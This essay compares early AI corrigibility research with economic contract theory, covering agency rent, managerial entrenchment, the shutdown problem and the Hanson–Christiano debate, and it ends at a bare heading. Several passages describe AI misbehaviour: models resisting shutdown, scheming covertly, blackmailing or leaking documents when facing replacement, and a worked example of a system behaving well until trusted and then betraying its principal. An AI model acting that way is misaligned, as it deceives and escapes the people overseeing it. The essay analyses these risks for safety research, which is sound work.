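# How much early corrigibility research drew on economic contract theory

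## What corrigibility research and contract theory each study

Corrigibility research is a branch of AI safety that studies how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Contract theory is a branch of economics that studies which agreements and incentives work best when information is private or nobody can verify what a party did. Both fields start from a person who delegates a task to someone or something whose goals may differ from that person's own. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström traces the early formal models of this situation to 1969. The paper that introduced corrigibility as a research problem appeared in 2015.

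Early corrigibility research asked how to keep an AI correctable, while contract theory studies the economics of delegated work. If the early corrigibility researchers did not know contract theory, they may have spent years rederiving its standard results. They may also have lost very little, if economists had solved a different problem. Deciding between these possibilities requires understanding what each field studies.

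### Corrigibility and the ideas around it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines an AI system as corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, modify it or shut it down. On their account, a corrigible system also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures when they break (or at least reports the damage), and keeps itself correctable even when it rewrites its own code or builds new systems. They also want a system that never has a reason to resist, rather than one that has a reason but is held back by a barrier, and this aim matters for any comparison with economics.

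The shutdown problem is a small version of this. The task is to design an agent that does its ordinary job well until it is told to shut down, then does so, and has no incentive to prevent or cause the order. This is trivial for simple machines but hard for a system capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a successor without a button. The opposite failure is just as possible, because an agent that scores better when shut down than when working has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues chose the button as a model of correction in general and did not expect engineers to put literal buttons on advanced systems.

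The usual explanation for why a machine would resist shutdown or changes to its goal is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Suppose one system maximizes the number of trees planted and another maximizes the number of equations solved. Survival is not a goal in itself for either system, but both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would mean fewer trees planted or fewer equations solved. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. If the programmers replace trees with shrubs, the first system will plant fewer trees, which is a loss by its current measure.

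Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what the relevant people actually want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) attribute the difficulty to the gap between a system's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior, and what its designers, its users and others it affects value. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets and never finishing the race. Corrigibility is a related problem, since people most need to correct a system when its goals are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also write that alignment has a clear analogue in a problem that economists had long studied.

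### The principal-agent problem

That problem is the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and better information. For example, a client hires a lawyer, or a board of directors hires a chief executive. Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001) reduces the subject to two ingredients: conflicting objectives and information that the principal lacks. If either is missing, the difficulty disappears. An agent who shares the principal's goals needs no inducement, and a principal who sees everything can write a contract that requires the right action and punishes any other. Real principals can rarely see everything. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1968 that the principal "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance."

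The principal may lack information about the agent's characteristics (a supplier knows its own costs but the buyer does not) or about the agent's actions. When the principal cannot observe an action, it cannot reward that action directly. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard.

Suppose a company hires a contractor for a project that will either succeed or fail. Careful work raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 but costs the contractor time and effort worth 10. The company can see whether the project succeeded but not how the contractor worked. The contractor has no savings to forfeit, so pay cannot be negative. The contractor would earn nothing elsewhere.

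If the company could observe the work, it would pay 10 for care and nothing for carelessness. Since it cannot, it has to attach the pay to success. Call the bonus for success *b*, with no pay on failure. The contractor then compares two averages:

- with careful work, 0.8*b* − 10;
- without it, 0.4*b*.

The contractor will work carefully only if 0.8*b* − 10 is at least 0.4*b*, so *b* must be at least 25. At that bonus the company's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, although the effort costs the contractor only 10. The other 10 is the agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum it would have accepted to take the job, because its actions or information are hidden. The rent arises because a careless contractor still succeeds four times in ten and can expect 0.4 × 25 = 10 without making the effort, so careful work must leave the contractor with at least that much.

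The rent also changes what the company chooses to do. Careful work adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so if the company could observe effort, it would pay for care whenever success is worth more than 25. When effort is hidden, care costs the company 20, so it pays for care only if success is worth more than 50. If success is worth between 25 and 50, careful work would produce more than the effort itself costs, but the company still doesn't pay for it. Economists call this outcome second-best and the outcome with observable effort first-best.

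Laffont and Martimort show that if effort costs ψ and raises the chance of success from π₀ to π₁, the smallest sufficient bonus is ψ/(π₁ − π₀) and the rent is π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀). They also show that the rent depends on a floor under pay as well as on hidden action. Suppose the contractor in the example can be fined. The company can then offer 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. Expected pay is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 for careful work, which equals the cost of the effort, and 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0 for careless work. The contractor has no reason to shirk and earns no rent. The rent shrinks one for one with the amount the agent can lose.

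Even where fines are possible, an agent's risk aversion adds a separate cost, because pay that depends on results also depends on luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. In the standard linear model, which Holmström sets out in his lecture, the agent's best share of each extra unit of output is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r measures the agent's risk aversion, σ² the noise in the performance measure, and c″ how steeply the cost of additional effort rises. When rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent should keep half. As the noise or the risk aversion grows, the share falls toward zero and the contract approaches a fixed salary.

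Better monitoring can make incentives cheaper. Under Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the outcome already reveals. Suppose an inspector also reports on the contractor's work. The report is favorable 90 percent of the time after careful work and 30 percent of the time after careless work, independently of whether the project succeeds. The company now pays only when the project succeeds and the report is favorable, which happens with probability 0.72 after careful work and 0.12 after careless work. The bonus falls to 10/0.6, or about 16.7, and expected pay falls from 20 to 12. The rent falls by four fifths, from 10 to 2, even though the inspector is wrong fairly often.

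However, more measurement does not always justify stronger rewards. Most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a bonus on the measurable task pulls effort away from the rest. If quality matters but cannot be measured, and the agent only divides time between quality and quantity, the best contract pays no bonus for quantity, even though quantity is perfectly measurable. In a related model by George Baker, the agent can raise the measured result by doing something the principal does not value. Holmström illustrates this problem with Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers hard to sell more products to existing customers. Some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million in profit, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

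### Incomplete contracts and control rights

Each of these models assumes that the two sides can write down in advance everything that might happen and what follows from it. Real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not cover every situation that may arise. A control right is the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to the idea in the summer of 1983, while trying to explain why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it. Their answer was that the owner of an asset holds the control right over it, so the buyer gains the right to make the decisions that a contract would leave open.

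Hart gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but the parties cannot list every possible impurity when they sign the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The plant has no other supplier nearby, so the mine's owner can demand a high price to switch to low-ash coal, which economists call hold-up. A plant owner who foresees this may build somewhere less convenient. Buying the mine solves the problem because the plant's owner can then order low-ash coal and dismiss a mine manager who refuses.

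Buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to have ideas. A manager who owned the mine could carry out any good idea and profit from it, but as an employee the same manager needs permission and may see the new owner take the gains. Which side should hold the control right therefore depends on whose investment matters more. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if the manager is indispensable. The authority to dismiss the manager is worth something only when a replacement exists, and without one the manager can still refuse to cooperate and ask for a huge raise.

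Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied this reasoning in 1992 to an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money. The entrepreneur enjoys running the company and may want to keep it going even when its assets would be worth more elsewhere. An investor with full control may close or change it too ruthlessly. Under some assumptions, the best arrangement gives the entrepreneur control in good times and the investor control in bad times. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg later found such clauses in venture capital contracts, where investors gain board or voting control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Of the economics described here, this is the closest to the shutdown problem, because it concerns who may stop an enterprise when the person running it would rather continue.

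The theory of control rights is still less settled than the theory of incentive pay. Hart concedes that economists have no tractable and widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts, and suspects they may never have one.

### What was in print before 2008

The year 2008 is a natural cutoff, because Omohundro's argument about self-preservation dates from it and later work on corrigibility builds on that argument. By then a reader could find all of the following in economics journals:

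- **1976.** Michael Jensen and William Meckling, *Theory of the Firm*. Managers do not reliably act for shareholders, and a manager who owns the company's equity has less reason to stray.
- **1979.** Bengt Holmström, *Moral Hazard and Observability*. The trade-off between incentives and risk under hidden action, with the informativeness principle.
- **1986.** Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Control rights under incomplete contracts, and why it matters who holds them.
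- **1991.** Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*. Rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort from what is not.
- **1997.** Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Delegation gives the agent more initiative and leaves the principal with less control.

The list is selective. Herbert Simon had published a formal model of the employment relationship in 1951, and James Mirrlees wrote a general treatment of hidden action in 1975 that circulated for years before a journal published it in 1999.

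Contract theory was already well established within economics when the workshop paper on corrigibility appeared. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for the prize that Hart and Holmström shared, recommends three introductory textbooks, all published by 2005. It also notes earlier economics prizes, in 1996, 2001 and 2007, for related work on private information. Hart and Holmström's own prize, which put the subject in the newspapers, came in October 2016, more than a year after the workshop paper.

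### Four grades of engagement

The comparison of texts uses four grades to describe how much AI researchers drew on contract theory. A yes-or-no answer would not distinguish a passing mention of employers and employees from a proof that uses an incentive constraint.

| Grade | What the text does with contract theory | What would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention it | A model of an AI and its programmers with no reference to delegation in economics |
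| 1 | Names the principal-agent problem | A sentence likening the AI to an agent and its makers to principals |
| 2 | Cites works on it | A reference to Holmström's 1979 article or to a textbook on incentives |
| 3 | Uses a model or result | A calculation of agency rent, or an argument that rests on who should hold control rights |

The grades measure what a text contains, not what its authors had read, and a researcher may know a literature well but consider it irrelevant. Zeros across the founding texts would establish that they made no visible use of the economics. That is a weaker claim than that the researchers didn't know the economics, but it is much easier to check.

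Expected utility theory came out of economics and appears throughout early writing on AI safety. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in the 1940s as a theory of choice under uncertainty, in which an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. A paper that cites only this theory gets grade 0, because the theory describes a single chooser facing an uncertain world, with no principal and no delegated task. Contract theorists use it too. The contractor who compares 0.8*b* − 10 with 0.4*b* is maximizing expected utility. The example belongs to contract theory because the company has to choose *b* before the work begins and predict how the contractor will respond, without ever seeing the effort.

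Laffont and Martimort make the same distinction in their history of the field. Economists first mastered choice under uncertainty, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's help. They then turned to the theory of teams, in which members of an organization know different things but all want the same result. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner brought this theory to maturity in 1972. Incentives entered the analysis only when economists allowed the members' goals to differ. The ruling is also practical, because Soares and colleagues state the shutdown problem for agents that maximize expected utility. A scale that gave credit for expected utility theory would therefore give credit to almost every text on the subject and would do little to distinguish them.

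## The case that corrigibility research repeated agency theory

By the early 1990s, economists had described agents that hide their actions, slant their reports, pursue the performance measure instead of its purpose and make themselves expensive to remove. From 2008 onward, AI safety researchers described much the same conduct in machines, gave it new names and treated the subject as unexplored. One could argue that they repeated earlier work when they could have started from an existing theory and focused on what is specific to machines.

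Some researchers hold something like this view. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) write of a recent term for deceptive AI behavior that "we find this term unnecessary", because economists already have one. The standard example of misaligned AI is a badly specified objective, and according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), economists, lawyers and political scientists more commonly call this a principal-agent problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likens badly specified objectives to incomplete contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did in 2018. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) writes that agency theory and agency law already supply "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the problems that AI agents raise. The article's 2025 version also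 quotes a December 2023 *Harvard Business Review* piece that compares alignment to the central problem of corporate governance.

These passages concern scheming, value alignment or the regulation of commercial AI agents, not corrigibility. The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to a direct attack in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where he complains that a feared AI catastrophe has no support in the large literature on agency, but he is criticizing a forecast, not the work on shutdown. No critic appears to have accused corrigibility research by name, in print, of repeating agency theory.

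The closest remarks to this claim come from corrigibility researchers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains corrigibility by comparing it to employment, where an employer can end the contract of an employee who ignores criticism. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) acknowledges a conflict of interest around the stop button and adds that managing it "is not new." However, that conflict is between the owners of a profitable AI system and a public that wants it stopped, not between the system and its programmers.

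### Three claims that need different evidence

The accusation combines a claim about citations, a claim about results and a claim about harm. Each can be true without the others.

Reference lists show whether AI researchers cited the economics, but not whether they knew it. Rauba and colleagues, for instance, work through a textbook example of hidden action without citing Holmström or Jensen and Meckling, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that they had never encountered the theory.

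A critic who claims that AI researchers rederived old results has to show that a particular later result follows from the assumptions of an earlier one. Similarity between the situations is not enough, because an employee who resists dismissal and a machine that resists shutdown may do so for different reasons, and a proof about the employee may rely on something the machine lacks, such as a wage.

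The hardest claim to show is that the repetition did harm. A critic would need to identify a specific mistake that the economics would have prevented, or a line of work that researchers abandoned after years and that an economist could have ruled out at the start. A rapid advance after someone imported an economic model would also be evidence. Rediscovery alone does not prove harm, since a capable researcher may derive a known result in a week. The greater loss may be the results that AI researchers never derived.

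Independent discovery is also common enough to need no special explanation. *Dynamic Deception* (2016), an economic study of long-running deceit, notes that finance and game theory, which are both within economics or close to it, had explored the subject separately since the 1980s. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares two theories of incentives that developed in parallel for sixty years. Since economists in neighboring fields can miss each other's work for decades, a missing citation in a computer science workshop paper is weak evidence of carelessness.

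### Scheming in the vocabulary of economics

Rauba and colleagues make the charge most explicitly in a January 2026 paper, although the paper is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They study a team of language models in which a supervising model assigns subtasks to specialized models, which do the work and report back.

They argue that such a team meets both conditions of a principal-agent problem: the supervisor lacks information, and goals conflict. The supervisor lacks information because each model sees material the others do not, because nobody can determine a model's intentions from its parameters, and because a model's stated reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. Complete monitoring would defeat the purpose of delegation, since checking every step can take longer than doing the task. As evidence of conflicting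 goals, they cite experiments in which models facing replacement blackmailed officials or leaked documents. They conclude that when both conditions hold, scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring.

They then classify "covert subversion", in which a model takes an unwanted action while avoiding detection, as moral hazard. They classify "deferred subversion", in which a model behaves well to gain trust or autonomy and exploits it later, as adverse selection. Economists use that term for problems that arise when one side has private information about itself before the deal. Their example is the seller of a used car who knows that it is defective.

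Rauba and colleagues say in their abstract that mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules to produce good outcomes among self-interested parties, "prescribes concrete actions" against such behavior, but the paper offers less than that. Their worked example concerns a gold miner, whose employer raises expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433 by paying a $100 bonus when the miner finds gold. They give no corresponding calculation for a language model. For AI systems, they ask what contracts, audits or reputation schemes would look like and leave the answers to future research.

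### Does deferred subversion amount to adverse selection?

The translation of deferred subversion is the more doubtful of the two. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about the experiments behind both terms, describes deferred subversion as a model behaving exactly as expected but for the wrong reasons. The model has a hidden type, as the car seller does, but the used-car problem requires no period of good behavior because the seller hides a defect only once, at the sale.

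The standard remedies depend on this difference. A warranty can separate good cars from bad ones because it costs the seller of a bad car more. If a sound car will need $100 of repairs and a defective one $1,000, a warranty that adds $500 to the price is worth offering only on the sound car.

Suppose a misaligned AI system receives tasks with stakes of 1, 2, 4 and then 8 for every later task. If it betrays the principal, it gains the stakes and the relationship ends. By behaving, it gains only a 90 percent chance of the next task. On the first task, waiting one round is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the system behaves. It also behaves on the second and third tasks, because the stakes are still rising and waiting is worth more than betrayal (7.2 against 4 on the third). On the fourth task, betrayal is worth 8 and waiting is worth only 7.2, so the system betrays. It acts exactly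 as an honest system would on the first three tasks, so the principal cannot use that record to tell which kind of system it has.

Economists have modeled this too, but in the theory of reputation. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by being useful, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize later models of this kind by saying that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

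Adverse selection occurs before a contract and moral hazard after it, but Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what contract an AI system enters. They suggest treating public release as the moment of agreement. A model that behaves well for a month after release and then betrays its user would then be a case of moral hazard, while one that behaves well for a month before release would be a case of adverse selection, even though the strategy is the same. Sobel's model also avoids this difficulty, because it explains long-term arrangements without binding contracts and so does not need a date of agreement.

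The critics are therefore right that economists had the idea almost forty years earlier, but they cite the wrong precedent. That also weakens the complaint about terminology. "Adverse selection" applies to used cars and health insurance as well as deceptive machines, but an evaluator who reads "deferred subversion" knows to distrust a clean record.

### A shopping assistant with two principals

Phelps and Ranson had earlier gone beyond vocabulary and run an experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023). They objected that AI safety researchers usually picture one designer and one machine. In practice, a company trains a model to suit a small group of people and then releases it to millions of users with other values. They argued that this makes some conflict between model and user unavoidable, and that further training cannot remove it. They proposed reducing the information gap and offering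 external incentives, as a company does when it pays a salesperson a bonus, whereas corrigibility researchers had mostly tried to change the machine's objectives.

Their test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played a shopping assistant told to act in the customer's best interests and also to represent a corporation. In one task the corporation was Shell, and the prompt described the assistant as a climate skeptic devoted to Shell's profits. The customer wanted an electric car if possible, and the shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 or a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000. In the other task, a control, the assistant followed OpenAI's ethical guidelines and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy.

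The assistant had to explain its choice, and Phelps and Ranson varied whether the customer, the corporation, both or neither would read the explanation. They tested each of these four conditions with two tasks, two models and two randomness settings, and ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 960 trials.

Both models chose the romantic comedy every time. In the car task, GPT-4 almost always sided with Shell, while GPT-3.5's choice depended on whether Shell would see the explanation. GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche in 80 of 117 recorded answers (about two thirds) when Shell would see it, and in 2 of 92 when Shell would not. Each condition had 120 trials, so 3 answers are missing from the first and 28, nearly a quarter, from the second. Even if all 28 had favored the Porsche, its share in that condition would have been 25 percent.

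The paper is an early attempt to study AI alignment with the methods of behavioral economics. It cites Jensen and Meckling, which places it at grade 2, but it does not use a contract model, and it leaves whether language models respond to incentives to later work. The conflict came from the prompt, which told the assistant to serve two parties who wanted different things. That supports the objection to the single-designer picture, but it is not evidence that an economic remedy works, and neither task involved shutdown or correction. The concern has outlasted the models. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls the developers, platforms and advertisers behind a user's AI agent "shadow principals."

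### Managers who make themselves hard to dismiss

The best precedent for corrigibility is managerial entrenchment, though none of these critics puts it at the center of the case. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) asked how managers can keep their jobs when the board has every right to dismiss them. They answered that managers invest the shareholders' money in projects that only those managers can run well. For example, a chief executive with a background in railroads might upgrade the railroad when a dividend would serve the owners better. Similarly, a secretary might devise a filing system that nobody else can follow.

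Suppose an investment of 100 gives a company an operating profit of 200 under its present manager, and an investment of 196 gives 280. Before the manager's pay, the company is worth 100 with the smaller investment and 84 with the larger, so the owners want the smaller one. A replacement manager would earn only 80 percent of the operating profit, which is 40 less with the smaller investment and 56 less with the larger. If the present manager can bargain for half of that difference, the larger investment raises the manager's pay from 20 to 28. A manager who also owns a fifth of the shares has a claim on a fifth of the company's value after pay, and so receives 20 + 16 = 36 with the smaller investment and 28 + 11.2 = 39.2 with the larger. The manager therefore prefers the larger investment, even though it leaves the company worth less. Once the money is spent, the board has no reason to dismiss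 the manager, because it would lose 56 of profit to save 28 of pay.

In the general model the manager invests up to the point where

β(αB′ − p) + (1 − β)f′B′(α − α₀) = 0.

Here β is the manager's share of the stock, and α and α₀ are the abilities of the manager and the replacement. B′ is the extra operating profit per unit of ability from one more unit of investment, p is the cost of that unit, and f′ is the fraction of a wider gap that the manager captures in pay. At the investment that is best for the company, αB′ equals p, which makes the first term zero. The second term is still positive, so the manager keeps investing.

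Shleifer and Vishny's analysis is close to the shutdown problem in two ways. First, they ask how managers should position themselves to pursue what they ultimately want, and deliberately leave open whether that is wealth, fame or perquisites. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, applied to one occupation nineteen years before Omohundro's paper. Second, they discuss severance pay as a remedy, citing a 1983 conjecture by Harry and Linda DeAngelo that a manager who loses little by leaving has less reason to become irreplaceable. Utility indifference, a method in corrigibility research, has a similar aim. It adds a correcting term to an agent's utility so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not it is shut down.

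The mechanism differs, though. The manager keeps his job by becoming valuable to the people who could dismiss him, and Shleifer and Vishny leave out more direct defenses such as anti-takeover measures. Soares and colleagues worried about a system that blocks its shutdown button or deceives the person who could press it, whether or not the system remains useful to anyone.

In *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (2004), Lambrecht and Myers model literal shutdown, the closing of companies in declining industries. They show that without the threat of a takeover, managers of debt-free companies always close the business too late.

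### Precedents and their dates

Other ideas in AI safety also resemble older work outside the study of entrenchment. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, about organizations that reward one thing and want another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Economists also studied when to trust a better-informed agent. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) traces that work through Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 analysis of an adviser whose interests differ from those of the person being advised, Holmström in 1984, Aghion and Tirole in 1997, and Wouter Dessein in 2002. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole for the point that real authority goes to whoever controls information, even when someone else keeps the formal right to decide.

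| Idea in AI safety | Economic or management precedent | Date | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | Managerial entrenchment (Shleifer and Vishny) | 1989 | The manager becomes valuable to the owners; an AI system might disable the button |
| The same means for different goals | Managers' final aims left open (Shleifer and Vishny) | 1989 | The model covers managers, not agents in general |
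| Continued operation past the best stopping point | Late closure of declining firms (Lambrecht and Myers) | 2004 | A takeover can force managers out |
| Gamed objectives | Rewarding A while hoping for B (Kerr); multitask incentives (Holmström and Milgrom) | 1975; 1991 | Workers shift effort among known tasks; an AI system may find a strategy nobody listed |
| Good behavior until trusted | Building and cashing in a reputation (Sobel) | 1985 | An AI system may recognize a test |
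| Deception of programmers | Biased advice (Crawford and Sobel) | 1982 | The adviser can only send messages |
| An operator with a button but too little information to use it well | Formal and real authority (Aghion and Tirole) | 1997 | The principal wants to encourage the agent's initiative |
| Indifference to shutdown | Severance pay (DeAngelo and DeAngelo) | 1983 | Owners pay money; programmers alter the utility function |

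Every precedent in the table is older than Omohundro's 2008 paper, so there is no dispute about which work came first, but the precedents differ in how strongly they support a charge of rediscovery. The work by Sobel and the work by Shleifer and Vishny both formally model behavior that AI researchers later described, so someone could compare the proofs. Kerr collects cases that anticipate the warning about gamed objectives, but he proves no theorem that later research could have repeated.

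Some of what Soares and colleagues asked for is harder to match in agency theory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the shutdown problem from their further demands, including that a system tend to repair its own safety measures when they break. An entrenched manager does the opposite. The remedies in Shleifer and Vishny aim only to make entrenchment less attractive or less feasible, and they do not produce a manager who restores the board's power of dismissal when it fails.

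## The case that agency theory did not fit the problem

A defender of the early corrigibility papers can argue that they had little use for agency theory because it describes a different kind of agent. A company can change the terms of a manager's job but not the manager's preferences, so on this view economists study how to pay people to act against their inclinations. In the model that Soares and colleagues used in 2015, programmers write the utility function that the agent maximizes, so corrigibility researchers can study which preferences to give it.

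### Hiring an agent and designing one

In the contractor example, the company paid 20 on average for care that cost the contractor 10, and it gave up on careful work altogether when success was worth less than 50. Both results arise because the bonus comes out of the company's own money. A programmer can award 25 utility points for success, or 25,000, without becoming poorer, so much of the trade-off between stronger incentives and higher pay disappears.

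Contract models also leave the agent at least as well off as it would be elsewhere, because a hired agent can turn the job down. This condition doesn't carry over to an AI system, which has no job to leave. Finally, a contract is useful to a company partly because a court will enforce it, but courts may be unable to hold a very capable machine to one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that AI systems seem to differ from human agents in a critical way. Human agents arrive with their own utility functions, whereas an AI system in principle shares its designer's goal, because the designer sets it. But the designer still has to choose what to reward, even if giving the reward takes nothing from them. Once the designer trains the system on a reward that differs from what people want, the conflict returns, and each side can do well by its own measure at the other's expense.

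One of the economists' remedies cannot be applied to a robot. If a contractor can afford it and does not mind risk, the company can sell the contractor the whole project for a fixed sum. The contractor then keeps all the proceeds and has every reason to work well. The sale works because the proceeds are money, which is what the company wanted from the project. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for a robot is to give it the true human utility function. Nobody can do this, and doing it would already solve the alignment problem.

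The defense also assumes that designers choose the utility function, which is less true of language models than of the agent in the 2015 paper. Developers of language models choose the training data and training signal, then test the resulting system to see what it tends to pursue. Rauba and colleagues disagree with the defense partly because such systems can acquire goals of their own. An agent whose maker only partly controls its goals is more like a new employee than the early papers supposed.

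### Why Soares and colleagues rejected penalties

The corrigibility paper contains an argument against the kind of remedy that contract theory offers, though Soares and colleagues don't present it that way. They considered adding penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button, and building new agents without buttons, but judged this approach generally unsatisfactory.

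Suppose a system has the wrong goal and knows that its programmers would change the goal if they found out. The system benefits if they keep believing the goal is right. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that benefit, and it covers only what the programmers have defined as deception. The system therefore has a reason to search for unusual ways to influence their beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues objected to the search itself, even if the programmers expect it to fail, because code that looks for ways to harm its makers is already a mistake. They compared such a system to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

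Part of this argument resembles Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. Penalizing a system for the kinds of deception its programmers have defined pushes it toward kinds they haven't, much as a bonus for measurable work draws a worker's effort away from other tasks. Economists conclude that the principal should sometimes weaken the incentive, whereas Soares and colleagues concluded that programmers should build a system that "never experiences such incentives in the first place."

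*Theory of incentives* (Bourlès, 2023), a set of graduate lecture notes, describes incentive theory's basic aim as dealing with unequal information, particularly when the parties' objectives conflict. If the agent in a model has no wish to misbehave, there is almost nothing for the theory to explain.

Economists have to take the conflict as given because employers cannot rewrite a manager's preferences. A programmer may be able to rewrite a system's preferences, so removing the conflict is a legitimate engineering goal, and achieving it would solve the problem. Soares and colleagues had not achieved it, and reported that none of their proposals met all their requirements. Their argument justified looking for solutions other than incentive pay, but it did not show that incentives would be useless if that search failed. The system would then still have some reason to resist its makers, and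 contract theory starts from that kind of conflict.

### Hanson's challenge

The fullest public debate over whether agency theory fits AI began in April 2019. It concerned forecasts of catastrophe rather than shutdown, but one participant, Stuart Armstrong, had coauthored the corrigibility paper.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a gradual failure in which machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police. Society comes to depend on these measures as they drift from what people want. Meanwhile, systems that seek influence spread because they are good at passing whatever tests people set, and humans may eventually lose control in a sudden breakdown.

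In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read Christiano's argument as a prediction about agency rent. He thought it plausible that when an agent does twice as much, its rent and the principal's losses also roughly double, which leaves the principal better off overall. Christiano seemed to expect losses large enough to leave people worse off than before they had AI, and Hanson knew of no support for that in the research on agency. That research had found that agency problems get worse when more of an agent's information and actions are hidden, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace, and agents can coordinate more easily. It had not found that smarter agents make these problems worse. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson equated with infinitely smart ones, and the rents in those models are still modest.

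He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with smarter ones. He thought anyone who claimed that AI was radically different needed to argue for it.

### Replies from Christiano and Armstrong

Christiano replied in the comments that the same models also assume an infinitely smart principal. He expected that a model with limited principals and agents would show losses like those from unequal information, since a principal could have worked out much of what it fails to see. He also denied that his forecast depended on unusual rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, grow rich, and then use their wealth in ways that agency models do not cover, especially if property rights are weak. He argued that the child monarch suffers when the neighboring kingdom gets smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and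 more to advisers at home to keep up.

Hanson was not persuaded, replying that only certain kinds of hidden information cause agency problems, such as information about ability and effort. He saw no reason to expect smarter agents to have much more of it. He added that some existing models did combine a limited principal with a fully rational agent and did not show huge additional rents, and he said that anyone who disagreed should produce a model. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that September, he said that Christiano's denial had left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought agency failure was the whole point.

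Hanson and Christiano were partly arguing about different losses. In the contractor example, the rent is the extra 10 the contractor takes home. If the contractor later uses that money to drive the company out of business, the damage may be enormous, but the rent is still 10. Modest rents in economic models are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a later conflict. Hanson's reading was still understandable, because Christiano had written about systems that manipulate the people they are supposed to serve, which is an agency failure.

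In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Armstrong took up the case of the monarch and listed child rulers whose agents had removed them. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his main administrator overthrew him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents under strong institutions, which punish the worst betrayals. If institutions could not restrain powerful AI agents, he thought, most of the research Hanson relied on would be irrelevant.

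A reader objected that Armstrong's cases were a heavily selected sample. To show that a gap in ability matters, Armstrong would have to show that agents depose child monarchs more often than adult ones, and he had not compared the rates. His cases do show that an agent can take everything from a principal, though not how often to expect this, so models with modest rents leave out something real.

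### The search for a weaker principal

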